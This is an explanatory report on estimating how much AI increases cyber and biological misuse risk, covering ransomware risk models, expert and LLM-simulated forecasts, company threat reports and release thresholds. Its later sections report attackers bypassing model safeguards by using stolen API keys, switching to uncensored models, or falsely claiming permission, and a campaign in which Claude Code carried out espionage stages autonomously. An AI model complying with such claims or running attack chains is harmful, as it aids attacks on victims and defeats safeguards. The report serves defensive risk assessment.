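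The team had three estimates of the number of attempts per year. Ten people could probably manage about 150. Working backwards gave 350 from known successes and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. The team chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. But the two higher estimates were based on a 10 percent success rate, and the rate in the finished model is 6.4 percent. At that rate, those estimates would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range, so by the team's own reasoning 200 may be too low.

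The team calculates the success rate using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Eleven qualify here, and two of those, scouting and preparing tools, are certain to succeed. The other nine have chances from 50 to 90 percent, and multiplying them gives the 6.4 percent. The least likely to succeed, at 50 percent, is execution, which means getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines. No step is a severe bottleneck, because making any single one certain could at most double the overall success rate.

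A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30 percent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000 and so adds $165,000 to the average cost of a successful attack. The $550,000 figure is shaky because the team took a typical payment of $106,000 from a survey by the security company Sophos and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom to the median in an earlier survey.

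Ten groups making 200 attempts each succeed about 128 times a year, for a total of about $102 million. As a rough check, the team calculated that if all affiliates earned ransoms at the same rate, their combined income would be about $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million.

### From test scores to risk factors

The baseline describes a world in which AI cannot solve even the easiest hacking tasks the team uses. To model a world with capable AI, the team needed indicators of AI ability that experts could connect to each factor. They reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that people had reported for a reward.

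The team bases each factor on one benchmark, using BountyBench for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for movement through the network, encryption and the damage. Some of the matches are poor. For example, the team uses Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography puzzles, but acknowledges that neither benchmark suits that step.

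They also had to convert a model's score into a level of difficulty, so they ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, partly by asking an AI model to compare them. OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3 model had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and those ranks add up to 113. Adding the ranks from 1 upward gives 105 at rank 14 and passes 113 at rank 15, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

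The team then invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each factor and level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert gave 50 such sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and answered everything again.

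The experts raised obstacles that a hacking test cannot measure. Some argued that a new ransomware group's main problem is being accepted as an affiliate, since LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware code without joining anyone, though victims may be less willing to pay a group they have never heard of. The experts agreed that AI could save a great deal of technical work, but some doubted that groups would want the extra attention that more attempts would bring.

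### Experts simulated by a language model

Repeating this process for all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates. Human experts therefore estimated uplift only for ransomware against small firms, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the estimates for the other eight. Murray and colleagues told it to answer as five different people, including a malware analyst, a network defender and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

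The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario to compare them with the human experts. Their estimates of the chance of completing each step differed by 6 percent on average and at most 15 percent. For quantities such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

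The gap could grow so wide because the model multiplies its estimates together. If one estimator's figures for groups and attempts are both 70 percent below another's, the total is 91 percent lower before any other disagreement. The chance of success also can't exceed 100 percent, so starting from 6.4 percent, AI could make the whole chain at most about 16 times as likely to succeed, while the number of groups and attempts could in principle grow much further. The human experts disagreed with one another most about the number of groups and attempts, and the disagreement widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

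Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but the same model played all five, so their opinions were not independent. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too.

### What the simulation produced

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which carries the uncertainty in each factor through to the total. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution of annual harm. Using a single expert for each repetition preserves any tendency of that expert to estimate high or low on every factor.

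The table shows the most likely values for the small-firm scenario, using the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effects. The middle column represents the best AI results available to the team in October 2025, and the last represents a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks. The team didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success, so the table holds those four constant. The bottom row is the product of the values above it.

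| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
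| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $630,000 | $630,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |
| Expected annual harm | About $100 million | About $250 million | About $560 million |

The AI of late 2025 doesn't change any single factor dramatically, but together the changes multiply the harm by about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, the better chance of success accounts for more than half of that increase. The team also used a logarithmic scale to divide uplift among the factors, because gains that multiply together add up to the total on that scale.

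The full simulation gives lower central figures. The most likely annual harm is $103 million with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with the hypothetical AI. The $103 million is close to the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline was found by multiplying most likely values, which usually gives a higher figure than the most likely value of the product when the distributions are this wide and lopsided. The spread of the simulated results matters more than these single figures. For the AI of late 2025, 90 percent of the results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion, about a 200-fold range.

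Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but the other results showed no consistent pattern by tier. Extra attempts per attacker were never the main cause of a change, because the simulated experts expected more attacks to raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. The ransomware models did not clearly show AI leading criminals to attack bigger victims, since the number of groups attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms barely changed.

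### Why the estimated espionage risk fell

In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell when attackers gained AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that current tools would cause friction and might mislead their users. Because the basic equation multiplies four factors, small reductions compound. If AI lowered each factor by 10 percent, expected harm would fall by about a third.

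A real fall of this kind is hard to believe for espionage, because a leading state's best hackers can stop using a tool that slows them down. The simulated experts themselves acknowledged that such a team would probably limit the friction. Murray and colleagues blame part of the fall on how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with this mean:

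> Mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

As an invented example, suppose a quantity's baseline ranges from 1 to 100, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5 to 20. The mean drops to 10.8, so the expected harm falls by more than half even though the expert predicted no change. The simulated experts often did replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

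The same problem lowered individual factors in several scenarios where the total still rose, so the estimated uplift in those scenarios is probably too low as well. The team could avoid this by asking each simulated expert how many times larger or smaller AI would make a quantity, then multiplying the whole baseline distribution by that ratio.

### Access, defence and other assumptions

Murray and colleagues assume in their estimates that every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. An estimator should add that factor now, with a separate value for each tier.

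The team keeps defences the same in every scenario while the attackers' AI improves, because it thinks attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders. That may hold for a small firm with no security staff, but small changes at each step compound for defenders too. If better defences reduced an attacker's chance at each of the nine uncertain steps by a tenth, the overall success rate would fall by 61 percent, more than enough to cancel the 2.4-fold increase in the table.

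Nine experts are also very few for such a skewed quantity. The simulation draws from each of them equally often, so one person with very high estimates can determine the average. If eight experts expected $200 million of harm and the ninth expected $10 billion, the mean would be about $1.3 billion, which none of them expected. The human estimates were skewed in this way, with a mean above the middle half of the results. One of the nine also gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

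Neither benchmark tests social engineering, yet the largest uplift was in amateur phishing, so that result must depend mostly on the simulated experts' prior assumptions about AI and phishing. The benchmarks may also no longer be useful for the best models. An AI that solves every task was hypothetical in 2025, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a hardened test network by itself, so the last column of the table may be closer to the present than the middle one.

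Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers or treat them as forecasts, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Those comparisons also need care, because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges that made the estimated espionage risk fall further than the experts' reasoning implied. The narrow ranges could have changed the order of other scenarios too.

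### Whether to ask for the total directly

The most basic public criticism of this approach is that multiplying the parts together may add little. One critic suggested describing the AI model to experts in detail and asking them how much annual damage to expect. They could allow for effects the equation leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses become very large, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. The critic also doubted that benchmark scores help much in predicting the impact of a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

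SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to answer, and cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates. They conceded that this benefit might be lost when the parts are combined. They also argued that people who answer one broad question may each have a different attack in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about AI or about the scenario. Defenders also can't tell from a single total which step to defend.

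The critic doubted that easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model built by the organisers hides that disagreement. The researchers accepted that their models are static and treat the factors as independent. They could add links between factors, such as profits and the number of attacks, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of those links too.

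SaferAI treats nuclear power as the precedent. In 1975, a US government study estimated the probability of reactor accidents by combining the chances of many individual failures. Critics attacked its numbers heavily, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed much of the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events that same year. The comparison supports making assumptions explicit enough for others to challenge. It gives less support to the total risk estimates, because criminals, unlike reactor parts, adapt when defences improve.

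The critic is probably right that experts should estimate the total, and the researchers are right that experts should also estimate the parts. If the parts multiply to $250 million but the same experts estimate the total at $1 billion, somebody has left out a factor or misunderstood a question, and the estimator can ask which. SaferAI would like to use both methods this way but has so far lacked the time and money.

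### Two estimates for biology

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so estimators have few success rates to work from. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk. But that limit is loose, because fifty years without an event would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an annual chance of almost 6 percent. Given this shortage of data, one well-known estimate was made by modelling the chain and another by asking experts for the total risk.

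Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) asks whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with great resources pose the greater biological risk. In the model, an actor who intends to cause harm must pass several independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so weak actors nearly always fail and powerful ones nearly always succeed. Power is distributed very unequally, with many weak actors and a handful of very strong ones.

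A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the result depends on the number of steps in the chain. It has 100,000 weak actors, who pass each step 10 percent of the time, and 10 powerful actors, who pass each step 90 percent of the time.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
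| 10 | 0.00001 | 3.5 |

With a long chain, almost all the risk comes from the ten powerful actors, even though they are outnumbered 10,000 to one. With a short chain, most of it comes from the weak actors. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusions using a continuous range of power. They find that the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. If AI doubled the weak actors' chance of success at every step, they would overtake the powerful actors in the six-step case, with 6.4 expected successes against 5.3. In the ten-step case, the weak actors' expected successes would still be only 0.01.

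When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged that one step much harder than the others might overturn their conclusion about which actors to fear. Suppose everyone in the simplified version can pass every step except one. If weak actors pass that step once in 1,000 attempts and powerful actors pass it half the time, the weak actors succeed 100 times and the powerful ones five times. If the weak actors pass it only once in a million attempts, their expected number of successes falls to 0.1, and the powerful actors again account for most of the successes.

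The model compares actors who already intend to attack, so it doesn't estimate how many such actors exist or how likely an attack is. But it gives a reason to study groups and states as well as individuals. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since made that argument about AI. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a passage in which they write that a focus on "lone wolf" virus terrorists leaves threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined.

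*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the total risk instead of its parts. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the added 1.2 percentage points correspond to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is an average, and the actual deaths would almost certainly be concentrated in a few years.

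In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore puts the current risk at 1.5 percent. But experts who thought the test was years away may have imagined that an AI able to pass it would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 is. They may also have treated a pass as a sign of fast general AI progress, in which case the fivefold increase isn't due to this ability alone.

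The survey also covered safeguards, which SaferAI's models leave out. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase. However, the experts did not have to say which actors the measures would stop, and screening would not stop a state that makes its own DNA.

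The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of the large laboratory trial of mid-2025, in which AI did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together once they had also seen one another's.

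They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. One way to get that doubling is to assume that novices account for a quarter of the baseline risk and become five times as successful, while everyone else's success rate stays the same. In Sandberg and Nelson's chain, novices would account for a quarter of the risk only if there were few steps or enough novices to make up for their failures. To use both results, an estimator therefore has to decide how many difficult steps remain after the laboratory work and who can complete them.

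## Checking estimates against observed attacks

In Murray and colleagues' baseline model of ransomware against small firms, ten criminal groups make about 2,000 attempts a year and succeed about 128 times. Checking these figures would require counting real attempts and successes, but nobody can count the failed attempts, which number roughly 1,870 in the model. Most fail when security software blocks a file or an updated server ignores a request, and the firm may never learn that a ransomware group was involved.

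Figures for total losses are easier to find, but they hardly test the model, because its estimates span a roughly 200-fold range that would include almost any plausible total. A stricter test would require separate data on each factor and on which attackers used AI.

### Who holds the evidence

| Data | Who has some of it | Why it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, including failures | Security companies and network owners | Most failures leave little trace, and few companies publish them |
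| Successes and losses | Victims, insurers, police, regulators and the firms that clean up after attacks | Many victims never report, and one break-in can lead to many reports |
| What the attacker could do without AI | The attacker, and sometimes an intelligence agency | Investigators usually have to infer it from the attack |
| Use of AI | AI companies, for models they host | They rarely learn what happened to the victim, and they can't monitor models on an attacker's own computers |

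Hardly anyone can link AI companies' usage records to investigators' records of attacks. An AI company may know that an account asked for help with malware, but not whether the malware worked. Investigators who later find that malware on a victim's network can't easily tell who or what wrote it.

Some attackers also use AI through other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The hacktivist got all of their AI access through stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Until someone notices such a theft, the company's usage records link the attacker's activity to the keys' owners.

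### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

AI companies have the best records of how attackers use their models, and Anthropic has published an unusually detailed analysis of its records. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Murray and colleagues also used.

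Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. The most common request was for malware, and it came from 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, the activity where the NCSC had in 2024 expected AI to provide the least uplift.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. They chose addition because in a formula that multiplies its factors, such as one for likelihood, a zero in any factor makes the result zero.

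One example is an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a working exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose the risk score has three parts, each worth up to 33 points, and this case scores 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for impact. Adding the parts gives 55, which would bring the case to an investigator's attention, but multiplying them gives 0, so the investigator might never look at it.

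These scores can help a company decide which accounts to investigate first, but they can't replace any factor in the basic equation. Like NIST's scores, they are not probabilities, and Guru and colleagues say they do not predict success. An account can score highly for malware that nobody ever used.

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Requests for help also shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts within the network rose 8.9 percent, while phishing fell 8.6 percent. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half, so the rise in risk doesn't reflect a wider range of methods.

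### How detection could produce the same rise

The study covers only accounts that one company caught misusing its models, so it misses attackers who used other companies' models, ran open models themselves or avoided detection. These may include the most careful attackers, and someone who expects Claude to refuse may never open an account. Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail.

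Detection also improved during the year, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the rise. To see how large that contribution could be, suppose there are 2,000 low-risk accounts and 1,000 riskier ones in each half-year.

| | Low-risk accounts caught | Riskier accounts caught | Riskier share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 33% |
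| Second half | 200 (10%) | 255 (25.5%) | 56% |

The only change in this example is that the company has become about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier attackers. Nothing suggests that better detection explains the whole rise at Anthropic, and the shift towards work inside networks is some evidence that attackers' behaviour changed too, though that evidence comes from the same detected accounts. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could apply its latest detection methods to a random sample of old and new activity, as far as its data retention rules allow.

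Even a real rise in the share of riskier users would not show how many attackers there are. If low-risk users moved to other models while the number of riskier users stayed the same, the share would rise without any increase in danger.

### Does skill still matter?

Security analysts have traditionally judged an attacker partly by technical skill. In Anthropic's data, technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, which means it accounted for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which is a small difference for sorting people into tiers.

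The true relationship may be stronger, because skill and risk are both hard to judge from an account's activity, and errors in measuring them weaken the correlation. If half the variation in each measure were random error, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28. The study may also have weakened the correlation by including too few of the beginners whom AI didn't help much, since a beginner who achieved nothing was probably less likely to be investigated than one who produced something alarming.

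Biasini and colleagues (2026) at Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network company Cisco, used different evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve. AI coding tools leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and the researchers collected these logs from attackers' machines. Novices built malicious tools that technically worked but did little, and they struggled to improve them, while advanced users built sophisticated and complex ones.

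Unlike one company's accounts, the logs cover several companies' products and can show what a person did after a model refused. In one case, an attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Attackers usually didn't need to switch, because models often complied after the user simply claimed to have permission. But Talos could collect logs only from attackers who left them where researchers could find them. These attackers may be more careless than most, and the experts among them may differ from more careful experts.

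The two findings are compatible if AI changes what people attempt more than how well they do it. Anthropic's score rises when a model contributes a lot to a serious harm, even a potential one, so a novice who asks an agent to break into a hospital could score highly and still fail. Biasini and colleagues looked at the tools people ended up with, which are a closer measure of the chance of success in the basic equation. For that factor, an estimator should give the Talos finding more weight and keep separate success rates for novices and experts, except for attacks that a model can carry out by itself.

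### The campaign that scored 100

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude Code to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude carried out many stages of the attacks and decided what to do next, while people intervened only at a few key moments.

This campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. An estimator who rated capability by counting techniques would have missed the most dangerous actor in the study. Guru and colleagues think the campaign was more dangerous because the attackers had built software around the model that let it link one stage to the next without waiting for a person, a capability that MITRE's catalogue doesn't include.

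Anthropic already knew how serious the campaign was when it published the scoring method, so the maximum score is not an independent test of the method. A better test would be to score new accounts early, then see which ones later cause serious harm. Anthropic can't run that test on accounts it bans immediately, because the people behind them can no longer use Claude through those accounts, and some will continue with another model where Anthropic can't observe them.

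This way of working spread quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had found it in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software also reproduced much of what the campaign's operators had built. Anthropic's published cases are a poor guide to how common this way of working is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they aren't typical misuse.

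### What Google's investigators saw

The Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on activity on Google's Gemini models, investigations at victims' companies by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, and its own research. This makes Google one of the few organisations that could sometimes connect an attacker's use of AI with the results of the attack.

The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a criminal campaign to steal login credentials. The attackers used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours, and stole thousands of credentials, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google's researchers compared the campaign's scale to the work of larger, better-resourced groups, SecurityWeek reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

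Six hours is a useful number for an estimator because it limits how many campaigns one group could run in a year. Calculating uplift also requires estimating how long the same group would have needed without AI. If it would have needed three days, AI made the group 12 times as fast. If the group had already automated most of this work, the gain might be small.

Other organisations repeat reports of attacks, so a single campaign can look like several. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, summarises the findings of Google's report. An estimator who counted both would count the same attacks twice.

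John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said in September that we can assume all threat actors use AI in some capacity and have benefited from it. If he is right, AI use no longer distinguishes dangerous groups from others, and no attackers without AI remain to serve as a baseline. An estimator would have to compare today's attacks with those of earlier years, when defences, targets and ransom payments were different, or attackers who use AI heavily with those who use it a little.

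### More attacks or more capable attackers

Reports of attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September but published no count. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

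Reports can rise eightfold without an eightfold rise in attacks, because one break-in can lead many victims to file reports. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If every affected customer filed a report, four such break-ins would produce about 800 reports. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the number of separate break-ins alongside the number of reports.

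A rise in successful attacks does not show that attackers have become more capable. An eightfold rise could come from eight times as many attempts, or from four times as many with double the success rate. The difference matters to defenders because a larger number of ordinary attacks calls for faster updates and better passwords everywhere, while more capable attackers could defeat organisations that already have both.

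The evidence about the autumn's attacks mostly suggests that AI tools increased the volume of attacks rather than giving attackers new abilities. The NCSC, for example, judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Google warned in a November report that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived, but Hultquist said the attackers weren't using groundbreaking methods. Mancini's (2026) *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* reports that the attackers were exploiting known, unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale.

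Some attackers have also gained abilities. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. Few such cases have been published, but even a few could matter a lot, because one unknown flaw in a widely used product can expose thousands of organisations.

Measuring the success rate directly would help separate the two effects. Researchers could set up identical decoy networks each year, then count how many attackers try to break in and how many succeed. Because the defences stay the same, a higher success rate would suggest better attackers. But the overall rate can mislead if the mix of attackers changes, as in this invented example.

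| | Attempts last year | Successes last year | Attempts this year | Successes this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) |
| All attackers | 2,000 | 51 (2.55%) | 10,000 | 105 (1.05%) |

Both tiers have improved, and novices now succeed five times as often. Yet the overall success rate has fallen by more than half, because novices now make a much larger share of the attempts. Anyone looking only at the bottom row would conclude that attackers had become less capable. The researchers would need to know each attacker's tier to avoid this mistake.

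### The claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security wrote that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The figure appears in the subtitle of their working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

The researchers attributed 2,272 (80.83 percent) of the 2,811 ransomware events on their list to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. Their table names eight such groups, led by LockBit with 815 events and RansomHub with 548, and the eight totals add up to exactly 2,272. So the researchers counted every attack by a group they labelled AI-enabled, whether or not the attack involved AI.

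The labels were doubtful too. For Akira, which had 314 events, the table cites a web page that describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction about the year after the study period. Removing Akira alone would lower the figure to about 70 percent. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017, years before criminals could use a modern language model.

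The statistic spread anyway. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) described it as drawn from comprehensive real-world data and not theoretical. The events in the data were real, but their link to AI came from how they were labeled.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont then dismissed the paper as almost complete nonsense with no proof, and fellow security researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Critics also said it was unclear how the paper's researchers had established that AI was involved, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

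Beaumont relied mainly on what investigators find when they respond to attacks. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that they still saw attackers using the usual methods to break in, such as stolen passwords and devices without the latest security updates. This is good evidence that AI had not transformed how ransomware groups got into networks, but weaker evidence that the groups weren't using AI at all, because a group that broke in with a stolen password could still have used AI to write the malware or the ransom note.

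Better labels would not have rescued the method. If all attackers now use AI in some capacity, as Hultquist suggests, the same calculation would attribute 100 percent of attacks to AI. An estimator needs the share of attacks that would not have succeeded without it:

> Share due to AI = (successes with AI − successes without AI) ÷ successes with AI

If AI raises the number of successful attacks from 1,000 to 1,100, about 9 percent of the 1,100 are due to AI, even if the attackers used it in every one. Incident lists don't show how many attacks would have succeeded without AI, so the estimator needs a separate baseline.

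### Guessing the attacker from the attack

Investigators rarely know who carried out an attack, so they have often inferred the attacker's tier from the quality of the attack. New malware written for a single target suggested a state or a very skilled criminal group. This inference was reasonable as long as few others could produce such malware.

Advanced tools can become much weaker evidence of a state attack once AI makes them available to more attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leading states run 100 campaigns a year and everyone else runs 10,000. Before AI, 80 of the state campaigns and ten of the others used advanced custom tools, so an investigator who found such tools could be 89 percent sure that a state was responsible. AI then lets 5 percent of the other campaigns, or 500, use equally good tools, while the number of state campaigns using them rises to 90. When an investigator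 finds such tools now, there is only a 15 percent chance that a state was responsible, even though states run as many campaigns as before.

Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. The hacktivist they investigated found a previously unknown flaw in website software, used it to break into at least four sites, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform in a separate break-in. Judging by these results, an observer could mistake one person working alone for a professional team. The undergraduates are a less clear example, since one of them had been an intern at a security company and was probably not a novice.

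Other clues depend less on technical skill. Anthropic linked one espionage operation to Russia partly through the operator's language and choice of targets, which included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. In another case, a criminal who scanned 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys also exposed the address of one of their own servers. The scanning was on the scale of a large organisation, but the mistake suggested someone less disciplined. Attackers can also plant false clues, and AI can translate their messages into other languages.

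Misjudging attackers' skill tier can hide AI's effect on novices. Suppose novices succeed 10 times a year without AI and 50 times with it. If investigators attribute the 40 extra attacks to skilled groups because the tools look sophisticated, the record will show 10 novice successes, the same as without AI. An estimator checking a forecast of fivefold uplift for novices would wrongly reject it, and would also overestimate how much AI had helped the skilled groups.

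Dividing each uncertain incident among the tiers is safer than assigning it to one. In the example with the states, an attack with advanced tools would count as 0.15 of a state attack and 0.85 of an attack by someone else, until better evidence arrived. Those fractions depend on how many people in each tier can now get such tools from a model, so they come partly from the estimate that the incidents were supposed to check. Cases in which police or an AI company have identified the attacker by other means are therefore especially valuable for checking the fractions.

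## Using actor tiers to decide on release

A developer needs an estimate of misuse risk mainly to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for this decision, and none of them sets a limit in expected deaths or dollars. Most of the rules require the company to protect a model better once it could give a specified kind of attacker a specified amount of help.

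### The companies' thresholds

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic calls its two misuse thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The table uses DeepMind's September 2025 wording for its thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

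| Threshold | Actor | Help that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: High | Novices with a basic technical background | Meaningful help in making a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: Critical | Experts, or nobody | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | Safeguards during development too |
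| OpenAI, cyber: High | None named | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | None named | Can, for instance, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a known weapon and using it | Filters, vetted access, bug bounties and security controls |
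| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist in creating a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
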